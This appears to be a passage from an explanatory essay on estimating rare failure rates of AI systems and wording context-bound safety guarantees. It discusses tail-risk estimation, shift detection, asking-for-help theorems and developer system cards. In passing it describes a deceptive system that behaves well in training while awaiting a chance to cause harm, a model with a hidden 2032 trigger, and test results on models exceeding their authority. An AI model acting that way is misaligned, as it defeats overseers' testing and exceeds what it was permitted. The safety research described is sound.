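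Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the models to fail more predictably. At first, many models became predictable by getting worse, so they blocked any change that raised a failure score. With this restriction, the squared forecast error for the worst password prompt fell by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. In the grid it fell by a factor of 14, about as much as with ordinary training to reduce failures. With a simple correction to the forecasts as well, the factors in the grid were 52 for their method and 26 for ordinary training.

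However, the training data in both examples included the rare kind of case. A developer who has never thought of dead signals could not put them into the training data, so her forecast would still be too low.

### Estimating a probability from inside a network

All of these methods need to find failures or near-failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating risk without finding any. It focuses on events so harmful that they must never happen. A model may cause such an event so rarely that billions of random inputs would not trigger one. Repeated tests without a failure cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

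The alternative is to calculate the probability from the structure of the network. Suppose a harmful action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, we can calculate the probability of the action as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without finding an input that activates all 20.

The result depends heavily on the features being independent. If one unusual input activates all of them together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. In the Center's own example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that models the network one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin flips and put the probability of a match at 50%.

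The approach could even work for a cryptographic hash function, where it is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the probability of a chosen output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. Importance sampling would fail here because it would never find an input that produces the chosen output.

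Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of short texts, such as random Spanish words or code fragments, with each token (a word or piece of a word) drawn independently. The methods estimated the probability that the model would output a particular token next. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random texts, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

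The paper's best method based on internals splits the network's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines the first part from each text with the second part from every text, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the network outputs a token only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one text in 10,000. Probably none of the real states would have two unusual parts, but about 43 of the artificial states would. This gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million if the parts are independent.

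Importance sampling and the method based on internals both did better than random sampling, but two versions of importance sampling outperformed the method based on internals. The version that changes each token's probability separately worked best on the smaller models, while the version that allows for interactions between tokens worked best on the larger ones. The Center also acknowledges that its approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

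The ranking is uncertain because it depended on adjusted estimates. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula breaks down when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often produced zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring formula that accepts zeros and needs no such adjustment. It also added a new method that works on internal states and breaks a very rare event into a series of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-billion chance can be split into nine successive one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's internals-based method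 on the two-layer model.

Wu and Hilton's method based on internals tends to overestimate, so it did better than the new one when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates. A safety auditor might prefer it for that reason. The figures for the rarest events are rough. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion random texts, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%.

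Researchers have continued to develop the theory on simpler networks. Hilton conjectures that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well, though someone may first have to point out the relevant structure. According to Parulekar and Liu, researchers including Hilton and Christiano have since outperformed random sampling on some networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the method would have to find.

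### A precise probability under the wrong distribution

Suppose one of these methods estimates that a policy fails with probability 10^−9 under D, and the estimate is accurate to within 10%. If the inputs that cause the failure become a million times as common, the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 1,000, a change far larger than the estimate's 10% margin of error.

A very small probability can still be useful to someone who can limit the shift. If no input becomes more than a million times as common, the risk in use cannot exceed that 1 in 1,000, apart from the 10% margin. Under the much looser KL budget of 0.0819, an estimate of 10^−40 from the structure of a network would keep the risk in use within 1 in 1,000. No test campaign could show a probability that low. At that level, though, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning matters far more than the estimate, as Ord and colleagues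 argued about the Large Hadron Collider. If there were one chance in a million that the 20 features always occur together rather than independently, the probability would be about 10^−8.

The Center warns that distribution shift might make its estimates "highly uninformative" about how often a system would act catastrophically in practice. It says the same problem affects adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the system on them. It offers three partial answers.

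One option is to add noise to the training inputs, so that the distribution covers more situations. In the extreme case, every possible input is equally likely, so any catastrophic input has a nonzero probability. But with the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, a particular text of 30 tokens would have a probability of about 10^−140, so only a method that can handle such small numbers could use this distribution. The Center adds that the catastrophic inputs in this distribution might be unrealistic and make up only a small part of those that occur in practice.

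Another option is to treat the process by which testers generate difficult inputs, for example with the help of other AI systems, as a distribution. Even if the testers never find a failure, a method for estimating low probabilities could estimate how likely their process was to produce one. The search would then provide more information about risk, but the estimate would not cover situations that the process cannot generate.

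The hardest case is a deceptive system, which has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it might be in training. Such a system may know of a future input that would give it a good opportunity to cause harm. If the developers cannot produce that input, the other two answers will not expose the system. The Center hopes to understand the distribution of inputs as well as the system does, so that the estimate includes any knowledge the system uses, but nobody has yet shown how to do this.

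In his talk, Hilton gave a different reason to want these estimates. When a listener asked whether the aim was really to calculate the probability or to find the dangerous mechanism, he used his example of the model that misbehaves from 2032. He described its trigger as a combination of three internal neurons, each of which checks one detail, such as the name of the president. The model misbehaves only if all three are active. Testers don't know which details would activate the neurons, so they randomise them. An estimation method may then show that all three neurons could be active together, even if nobody can construct an input that activates them. The developers can then select against that mechanism or remove it.

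If each of the three neurons is independently active on one test input in 1,000, the estimate is one in a billion. On real inputs in 2032 all three would be active every time, so the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion as a forecast. But it is above zero, and developers can examine the mechanism that makes it so. The choice of D is therefore less critical, since D only has to give the dangerous combination a high enough probability for the method to detect. The mechanism stays hidden if D does not randomise the detail that the model checks.

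The argument also requires that a harmless model would have a much lower probability of causing the harm. The Center expects this for large-scale catastrophes, because they require such complicated actions that a system would hardly ever cause one by accident. It does not expect this for ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, which it does not count as a catastrophe. A delivery robot with no hidden fault can still cause a collision by mistake, so a probability above zero would not be enough to tell whether a robot has such a fault. Wu and Hilton's experiments have so far tested only how accurately the methods estimate probabilities, not whether they find dangerous mechanisms in trained models.

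### Searching every environment

Christiano's "learning with catastrophes" scheme does not need D. It mainly requires a checker that can tell from any record of a policy's observations and actions, even an invented one, whether the policy caused a catastrophe. Before deployment, the developer searches all possible environments for one in which the policy causes a catastrophe, and rejects the policy if she finds one. A policy that passes a complete search is safe however often each environment occurs. Minimax regret does not depend on these frequencies either, but it limits how far a policy falls short of the best one, while this search rules out specific events.

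The search is hard to complete. If 300 yes-or-no features describe a crossing, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible crossings. A computer that had checked a billion per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^27. A more efficient search, such as Uesato and colleagues' guided testing, can find failures much sooner, but if it finds none, the developer can't conclude that none exist. The hash function shows that some failures may be practically impossible to find by any search.

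She could complete a coarser search by staging crossings in every combination of a few conditions, such as rain, darkness or a dead signal, without knowing how common each combination is. But she would test only a few examples of each combination and have to assume that the rest are like them, so her conclusion would again depend on how she chose the examples.

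## How to word a guarantee so that it holds

The developer has to report her result in a sentence that a city council can act on. Suppose she writes that the robot "fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000." She has recorded three failures in 30,000 ordinary crossings and 50 failures in 100 staged crossings at dead signals. Her sentence is true for the city she had in mind but not for one where one signal in 100 is dead, and a reader can't tell which city she means.

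In safety-critical industries, engineers tie such guarantees to a context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". For a failure rate, much of that context is how often different situations occur, which the developer can state in numbers.

### How she sampled, and what she found in each class

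She first states where her tests came from. If she writes that she drew the ordinary crossings at random from her company's routes in its home city over one year, another team can check her rate by drawing a fresh sample the same way. The phrase "in extensive testing" would not give them enough information to do that. If she had picked crossings because they were difficult, she would have to say that her rate describes difficult crossings. She also names the version of the policy and defines a failure, since counting only collisions would give a lower number than counting hard braking too.

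Next she reports each situation class separately, with an upper bound from the Clopper–Pearson formula.

| Situation class | Tests | Failures | Upper bound on failure rate, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossings | 30,000 | 3 | 0.00034 |
| Dead signals | 100 | 50 | 0.62 |
| Anything else | 0 | none observed | 1 |

Each of the two calculated bounds has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so she can claim both together at 98% confidence. The bound in the last row is 1 because she has no tests there. A machine that operates continuously has no separate runs to count, but Bishop and Povyakalo show that their bound for several classes also works with hours of failure-free operation in place of tests. The result is then an upper bound on the rate of failures per hour.

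### The break-even frequency

The council wants to know how common dead signals can become before the risk reaches t, the highest level it accepts. Setting the two-class formula equal to t gives

(1 − p)·r0 + p·r1 = t,

p·(r1 − r0) = t − r0,

p* = (t − r0)/(r1 − r0).

This p* is the break-even frequency. It exists when the robot's failure rate is below t at ordinary crossings and above t at dead signals. If the robot met the limit at dead signals too, no frequency of dead signals could raise the risk above t.

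With the robot's true failure rates and a limit of 1 in 1,000, p* is 0.0009/0.4999, or about 0.0018, so the robot meets the limit if no more than one crossing in 555 has a dead signal. That is 18 times the frequency the developer assumed, but less than a fifth of the frequency in the city with many power cuts. If the robot failed at every dead signal, p* would be about 0.0009, or one crossing in 1,111.

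The formula also shows which repairs would let the robot work in more cities. Halving the failure rate at ordinary crossings raises p* only from 0.0018 to 0.0019. Lowering the failure rate at dead signals from 50% to 1% raises it to 0.09, so up to one crossing in 11 could have a dead signal.

The developer doesn't know the true rates, so she has to use her upper bounds, which give a p* of about 0.0011, or one crossing in 930. Her earlier evidence, 3,000 crossings without a failure, bounds the failure rate at ordinary crossings only at 0.000998. If she had used that bound and assumed that the robot always fails at dead signals, p* would have been about one crossing in 500,000. A failure-free record that is only just long enough to support the limit leaves almost no allowance for failures at dead signals. She therefore needs more tests at ordinary crossings, as well as the extra tests of rare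 classes that Bishop and Povyakalo recommend.

### Checking the frequency against a log

The council can compare p* with a log of runs in its own city. If dead signals make up a share p* of runs, the chance that n runs include none is (1 − p*)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p*),

which is about 1,660 when p* is 0.0018. A log of 1,660 runs without a dead signal therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that dead signals are rarer than the break-even frequency. If the robot always fails at dead signals, the council needs about 3,330 runs.

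A city where one signal in 10,000 is dead has an 85% chance of passing the shorter check and a 72% chance of passing the longer one. About 2,630 runs with only one dead signal support the same conclusion as 1,660 with none. As with test runs, though, the council must choose the number of runs before it looks at any results.

The log must record every dead signal, including those the robot mistook for working ones. If it misses half of them, the council needs twice as many runs, so somebody should check a random sample of the footage. The log must also cover the routes and hours the robot will work. If the operator keeps the fleet indoors during power cuts while compiling the log, it will understate how often a robot that works through power cuts meets a dead signal.

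Independent crossings are harder to get. A fleet that makes 5,000 crossings a day collects 1,660 in eight hours, but eight hours without a power cut is very weak evidence about the whole year. If a power cut always darkened every signal in the city for a whole day, the council would have to count days instead of crossings, and 1,660 days is about four and a half years. The electricity company may have records that go back that far, but the robot's log almost certainly doesn't.

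Finally, a log describes the past, and it measures only p. The failure rates r0 and r1 come from the developer's tests, so the check also assumes that each kind of crossing is no harder in the new city than in the old one.

### Situations nobody listed

A critic can object that this protects the council only against dangers that somebody thought of. The developer listed dead signals because she knew about power cuts, but she did not think to list funeral processions.

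She can answer by keeping the last row of her table in the calculation. Any crossing that fits neither of the named classes goes into a class of unrecognised situations, and she counts every crossing in that class as a failure. Suppose she allows dead signals to make up one crossing in 2,000 and unrecognised situations one in 3,000. Using her upper bounds, the risk is at most

0.00034 + 0.0005 × 0.62 + 0.00033 × 1 ≈ 0.00098,

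which is just within the limit. She doesn't have to know what the unrecognised situations are, but somebody has to count them.

In the earlier example of a city with 1,000 kinds of rare situation, 7.4% of crossings were of a kind the developer had never seen. Counting all of these as failures would put the estimated risk far over the limit, although the robot may handle most of them well. To get a lower estimate, she could draw crossings at random from the unrecognised class and test the robot on them without identifying their kinds. If it handled 1,000 of them without a failure, its failure rate in that class would be at most 0.0046 at 99% confidence, and the class would add at most 0.00034 to the risk. She would then have to assume that the mix of situations within the class stays the same.

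The critic is right about situations that look ordinary but are not. For example, a CoinRun level with a moved coin would have gone into the ordinary class. A list of classes doesn't help with such situations, and the first sign of trouble may be a rise in failures.

### When the claim lapses

The developer's last clause therefore lists the conditions under which the guarantee expires. It should expire if she retrains the policy or changes the robot's sensors, because she ran her tests before the change. It should also expire on a fixed date, so that somebody has to review the evidence again, or earlier if events in the fleet's log contradict it.

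For that, she has to choose the period over which to average the frequencies. If she averages over a year, a city with a single day-long blackout may have dead signals at only one crossing in 10,000, yet a fleet making 5,000 crossings a day would fail about 91 times on the day itself. She decides to claim nothing about such days, and her full statement now reads:

> Version 7 of the policy fails in at most 1 crossing in 1,000, at 98% confidence, on any day when dead signals make up at most 1 crossing in 2,000 and unrecognised situations at most 1 in 3,000. We tested it on 30,000 ordinary crossings, drawn at random from our routes in one city over one year, and it failed three times. We also staged 100 crossings at dead signals, and it failed 50 times. We count every unrecognised situation as a failure. We assume that ordinary crossings and dead signals are no harder for the robot than they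 were in our tests. We will withdraw this claim after 12 months, or sooner if the policy or its sensors change or if the fleet records six dead signals, five unrecognised situations or ten failures in one day.

The three daily limits are for a fleet that makes 5,000 crossings a day. If dead signals occurred independently at exactly one crossing in 2,000, the fleet would meet six or more on about 4% of days. By the same reasoning, the other two limits would each give a false alarm on about 3% of days. False alarms will be much rarer if the true frequencies and the true risk are well below what the claim allows.

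In the city where one signal in 100 is dead, the fleet meets its sixth dead signal after about 600 crossings, by which time it has failed about three times. It reaches its tenth failure after nearly 2,000 crossings. Counting situations is therefore faster and involves fewer accidents. Counting failures is still worth doing because it works even if nobody knows what causes them.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, turned the counting of failures into a formal test. They train a policy with a PAC-Bayes upper bound, C̄, on its average loss in environments like those in training. The robot then runs in n new environments and has an average loss of C′. They calculate

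Δ = C′ − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) − C̄.

The square root allows for chance variation in the new environments. If Δ is above zero, the detector reports that the new environments are harder for the policy than the training ones. When they are not harder, the probability of this mistake is at most δ + δ′, where δ is the chance that C̄ is wrong. The detector can use a similar test in the other direction to report that they are no harder. If neither test succeeds, it reports "unknown".

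In one experiment, a robot arm trained to pick up mugs had to pick up bowls instead. C̄ was 0.1, the permitted rate of false alarms was 5%, and δ was 0.01. If the arm drops its first three bowls, Δ is 1 − 0.73 − 0.1 = 0.17, and the detector raises the alarm. Three bowls were enough to trigger the alarm with the real arm, and four were enough in simulation.

The detector responds only to changes that affect the task. In a simulated obstacle course that differed from training but was no harder for the drone, it raised an alarm in 0.1% of test sets. Two standard detectors, which monitor the outputs of the policy's neural network, raised alarms in 98.6% and 100%. The detector can also respond to changes that don't show up in the policy's inputs. When Farid and colleagues used a fan to blow air at a real drone that steered using only depth images, the detector raised an alarm at the highest wind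 speed. But ten flights through narrower gaps were too few for a conclusive result.

Farid and colleagues assume that the new environments are independent draws from one distribution and that the robot can measure its own loss after each run. A delivery robot would detect a collision but might not detect a driver braking behind it. The formula is also slow to raise the alarm when failures are rare. With a limit of 0.001 in place of C̄ and the same false-alarm rate, it would require 95 failures in a day's 5,000 crossings. An exact binomial calculation requires only ten, so the developer's statement uses ten.

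She also shouldn't wait for the detector to confirm that a new city is no harder. For a robot that fails once in 6,700 runs, that would take more than 70 million crossings without a failure. The council can more easily test whether the risk is below its own limit.

The method works on batches of runs and can detect a problem only after the robot has failed, so someone has to bear the failures that show the guarantee no longer holds. Farid and colleagues suggest that later versions might use predicted losses instead of observed ones.

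### Claiming less and stopping more often

The developer can avoid some of those failures by promising less. She could claim a failure rate only for the crossings the robot recognises, and have it stop or call a person at all others. Let m be the share of dead signals that the robot fails to recognise. It then crosses at a dead signal only with probability m, and the break-even frequency becomes

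p* = (t − r0)/(m·r1 − r0).

If it misses one dead signal in 20, p* rises from 0.0018 to 0.036. Dead signals could make up one crossing in 28 before the risk reached the council's limit, although the robot still can't cross at them safely.

A robot that never leaves the kerb would satisfy such a claim, so the developer also has to report how often the robot declines to cross and who answers its calls. The claim needs a limit on the number of calls as well. Suppose the robot stops by mistake at 1% of ordinary crossings. A fleet making 5,000 crossings a day would then make about 50 calls a day in the developer's home city, nearly 100 in the city with many power cuts, and over 220 on the day of a blackout. If the staff can handle only 100, the robots wait in the street, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco.

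In other settings, stopping can reduce helpfulness very little. Plaut describes a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as a web browser. When the models were instructed to quit if they could not rule out harm, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Another language model did the scoring, and the experiment did not separate the effect of quitting from that of being told to be careful.

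The miss rate m also comes from tests, so it has its own assumed distribution. If the robot recognises 59 out of 59 staged dead signals, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 20, but only for dead signals like those 59. Suppose she staged them all by day, and the robot misses half of the dead signals it meets at night when a power cut has also put out the street lamps. If all the dead signals in a city occur in those conditions, p* is one crossing in 278 instead of one in 28. The same limit applies to programs that detect unfamiliar inputs in general, because developers measure their error rates on collections of unfamiliar inputs that somebody chose. In CoinRun, several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. The table in a narrowed claim should therefore list the detector's tests by class, as it does the robot's.

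### What asking for help can guarantee

Some theorems cover the agent and its requests for help together. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with an example of why help is necessary. An agent has two actions, one that earns a reward forever and one that leads into a trap, a state from which the agent can never again earn anything. If the agent doesn't know which action leads into the trap, no method of learning by trial can be safe, because the first try may be the one that traps it.

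Kosoy's agent can delegate a decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it delegates. It removes a hypothesis once the evidence has made it improbable enough, and so accepts a small, calculated risk.

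She proves that the agent's average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of its planning horizon. The number of delegations grows no faster than about the fourth root of the horizon. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on the average shortfall halves and the limit on delegations doubles.

The proof doesn't require independent observations, but it does require finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. Each hypothesis specifies the probabilities of what happens next, including how often signals stop working, so the theorem doesn't apply if no hypothesis has the true frequency. The developer could add hypotheses to cover more frequencies, but having ten times as many makes the limit on the shortfall more than 30 times larger.

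Plaut and colleagues replace the list of world models with a measure of similarity. Their agent asks its mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it now has in mind, and also at random now and then. As already described, both the rate of asking and the extra chance of catastrophe approach zero, but the proof allows this to happen very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation and T is the number of steps, the limit on the share of steps with a question falls roughly as

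T^(−1/(4n + 2)).

To halve that limit, the agent has to run 64 times as long with one number and about four trillion times as long with ten. A camera image has many thousands of numbers, so the theorem gives the developer no useful estimate of how many staff she will need, although a real agent might ask far less often than the limit allows.

Frequencies matter in this theorem too. One version allows situations to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but requires the mentor's behaviour to come from a rather restricted class. The other allows a wider class of mentors but requires that no set of situations ever be more than 1/σ times as common as under a uniform distribution. This caps the frequency ratio, as in the robust sets of distributions discussed earlier, and the upper bound on the extra chance of catastrophe grows in proportion to 1/σ.

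These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that walks into traffic at a dead signal has no shortfall if the mentor would do the same. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better not to use such an agent where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the approach to agents that can reach infinitely many states and never get to start again, but it still depends on a mentor in the same way.

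These proofs assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut considers unrealistic. He also describes a newer result for agents that have no mentor but can always choose a safe action that earns nothing. Such an agent takes other actions only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops taking them in any part of that region once it has enough evidence that they do more harm than good there. The longer the agent is due to run, the larger the region it may explore. Its average shortfall approaches zero if rewards change gradually from one situation to the next and the situations are independent draws from a single distribution. The developer doesn't have to guess this distribution, because it is the one the agent encounters in use, but the proof no longer applies if the distribution changes.

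### Can a council use such a claim?

The developer's statement now shows the council what it has to find out, though a council member might complain that, with so many conditions, it no longer states whether the robot is safe. One call to the electricity company may settle whether dead signals occur at fewer than one crossing in 2,000, and the council would not have known to ask if it had only the original sentence.

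The council can also put its own limit into the formula. If it accepts one failure in 200 crossings instead of one in 1,000, the break-even frequency based on the true failure rates rises to one crossing in 102. The city where one signal in 100 is dead would then exceed the limit only slightly, and the council might ask for a small repair to the policy instead of rejecting it.

A statement listing fifty classes would be unreadable, but the developer could move most of them to an appendix because their break-even frequencies would be far above anything in the city's records. The council needs to look closely at the few classes whose break-even frequency is near the recorded frequency, or for which it has no records. Without records, it can't yet rely on the claim.

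### What AI developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested its new model, is fairly open about the distributions behind some of its figures. For one set of tests, OpenAI built conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also says that the results for users under 18 do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. In another test, attacking programs wrote the prompts, and the card gives 95% confidence intervals for the share that the model refused. Those intervals account for chance variation in the sample of attacks, but not for a change in the kind of attack.

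These notes explain what the rates do not describe. To estimate the risk in use from the rates, a reader would also need to know how common the difficult conversations are. If a model failed in 10% of them, and one real conversation in 10,000 were that difficult, these conversations would add one failure per 100,000 conversations to the total. If they were 100 times as common, they would add one per 1,000.

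Some of the card's figures come from work that resembles ordinary use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers' tasks may differ from those of OpenAI's staff. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

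A launch announcement has less room for such notes. In one, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. A result of 0% rules out less when the test has fewer runs. If the test had 100 runs, the true rate in that test could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. How often the model exceeds its authority in use also depends on how often customers give it such tasks.

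According to OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, AI developers generally test models on prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI now also replays past conversations before release, with the new model writing the replies, and counts how often it misbehaves. The assumed distribution is then recent real use, which is much closer to what a chatbot developer needs. The paper also finds that models show about as much awareness of being tested in these replays as in real use, unlike in traditional tests.

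*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports an OpenAI study of GPT-5.4 that replayed conversations from before the release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. Predicting a direction is easier than predicting a rate. The replays also will not include any new kinds of request that a new model attracts, so the developer would need a class for unrecognised conversations and a rule for withdrawing the forecast.

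Outsiders can hardly check any of this because, as OpenAI points out, users' conversations are private and independent researchers generally can't see them. OpenAI has therefore looked into whether outside groups could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A failure rate measured that way would apply to the people whose conversations are in WildChat, and anyone who quoted it would have to say so.
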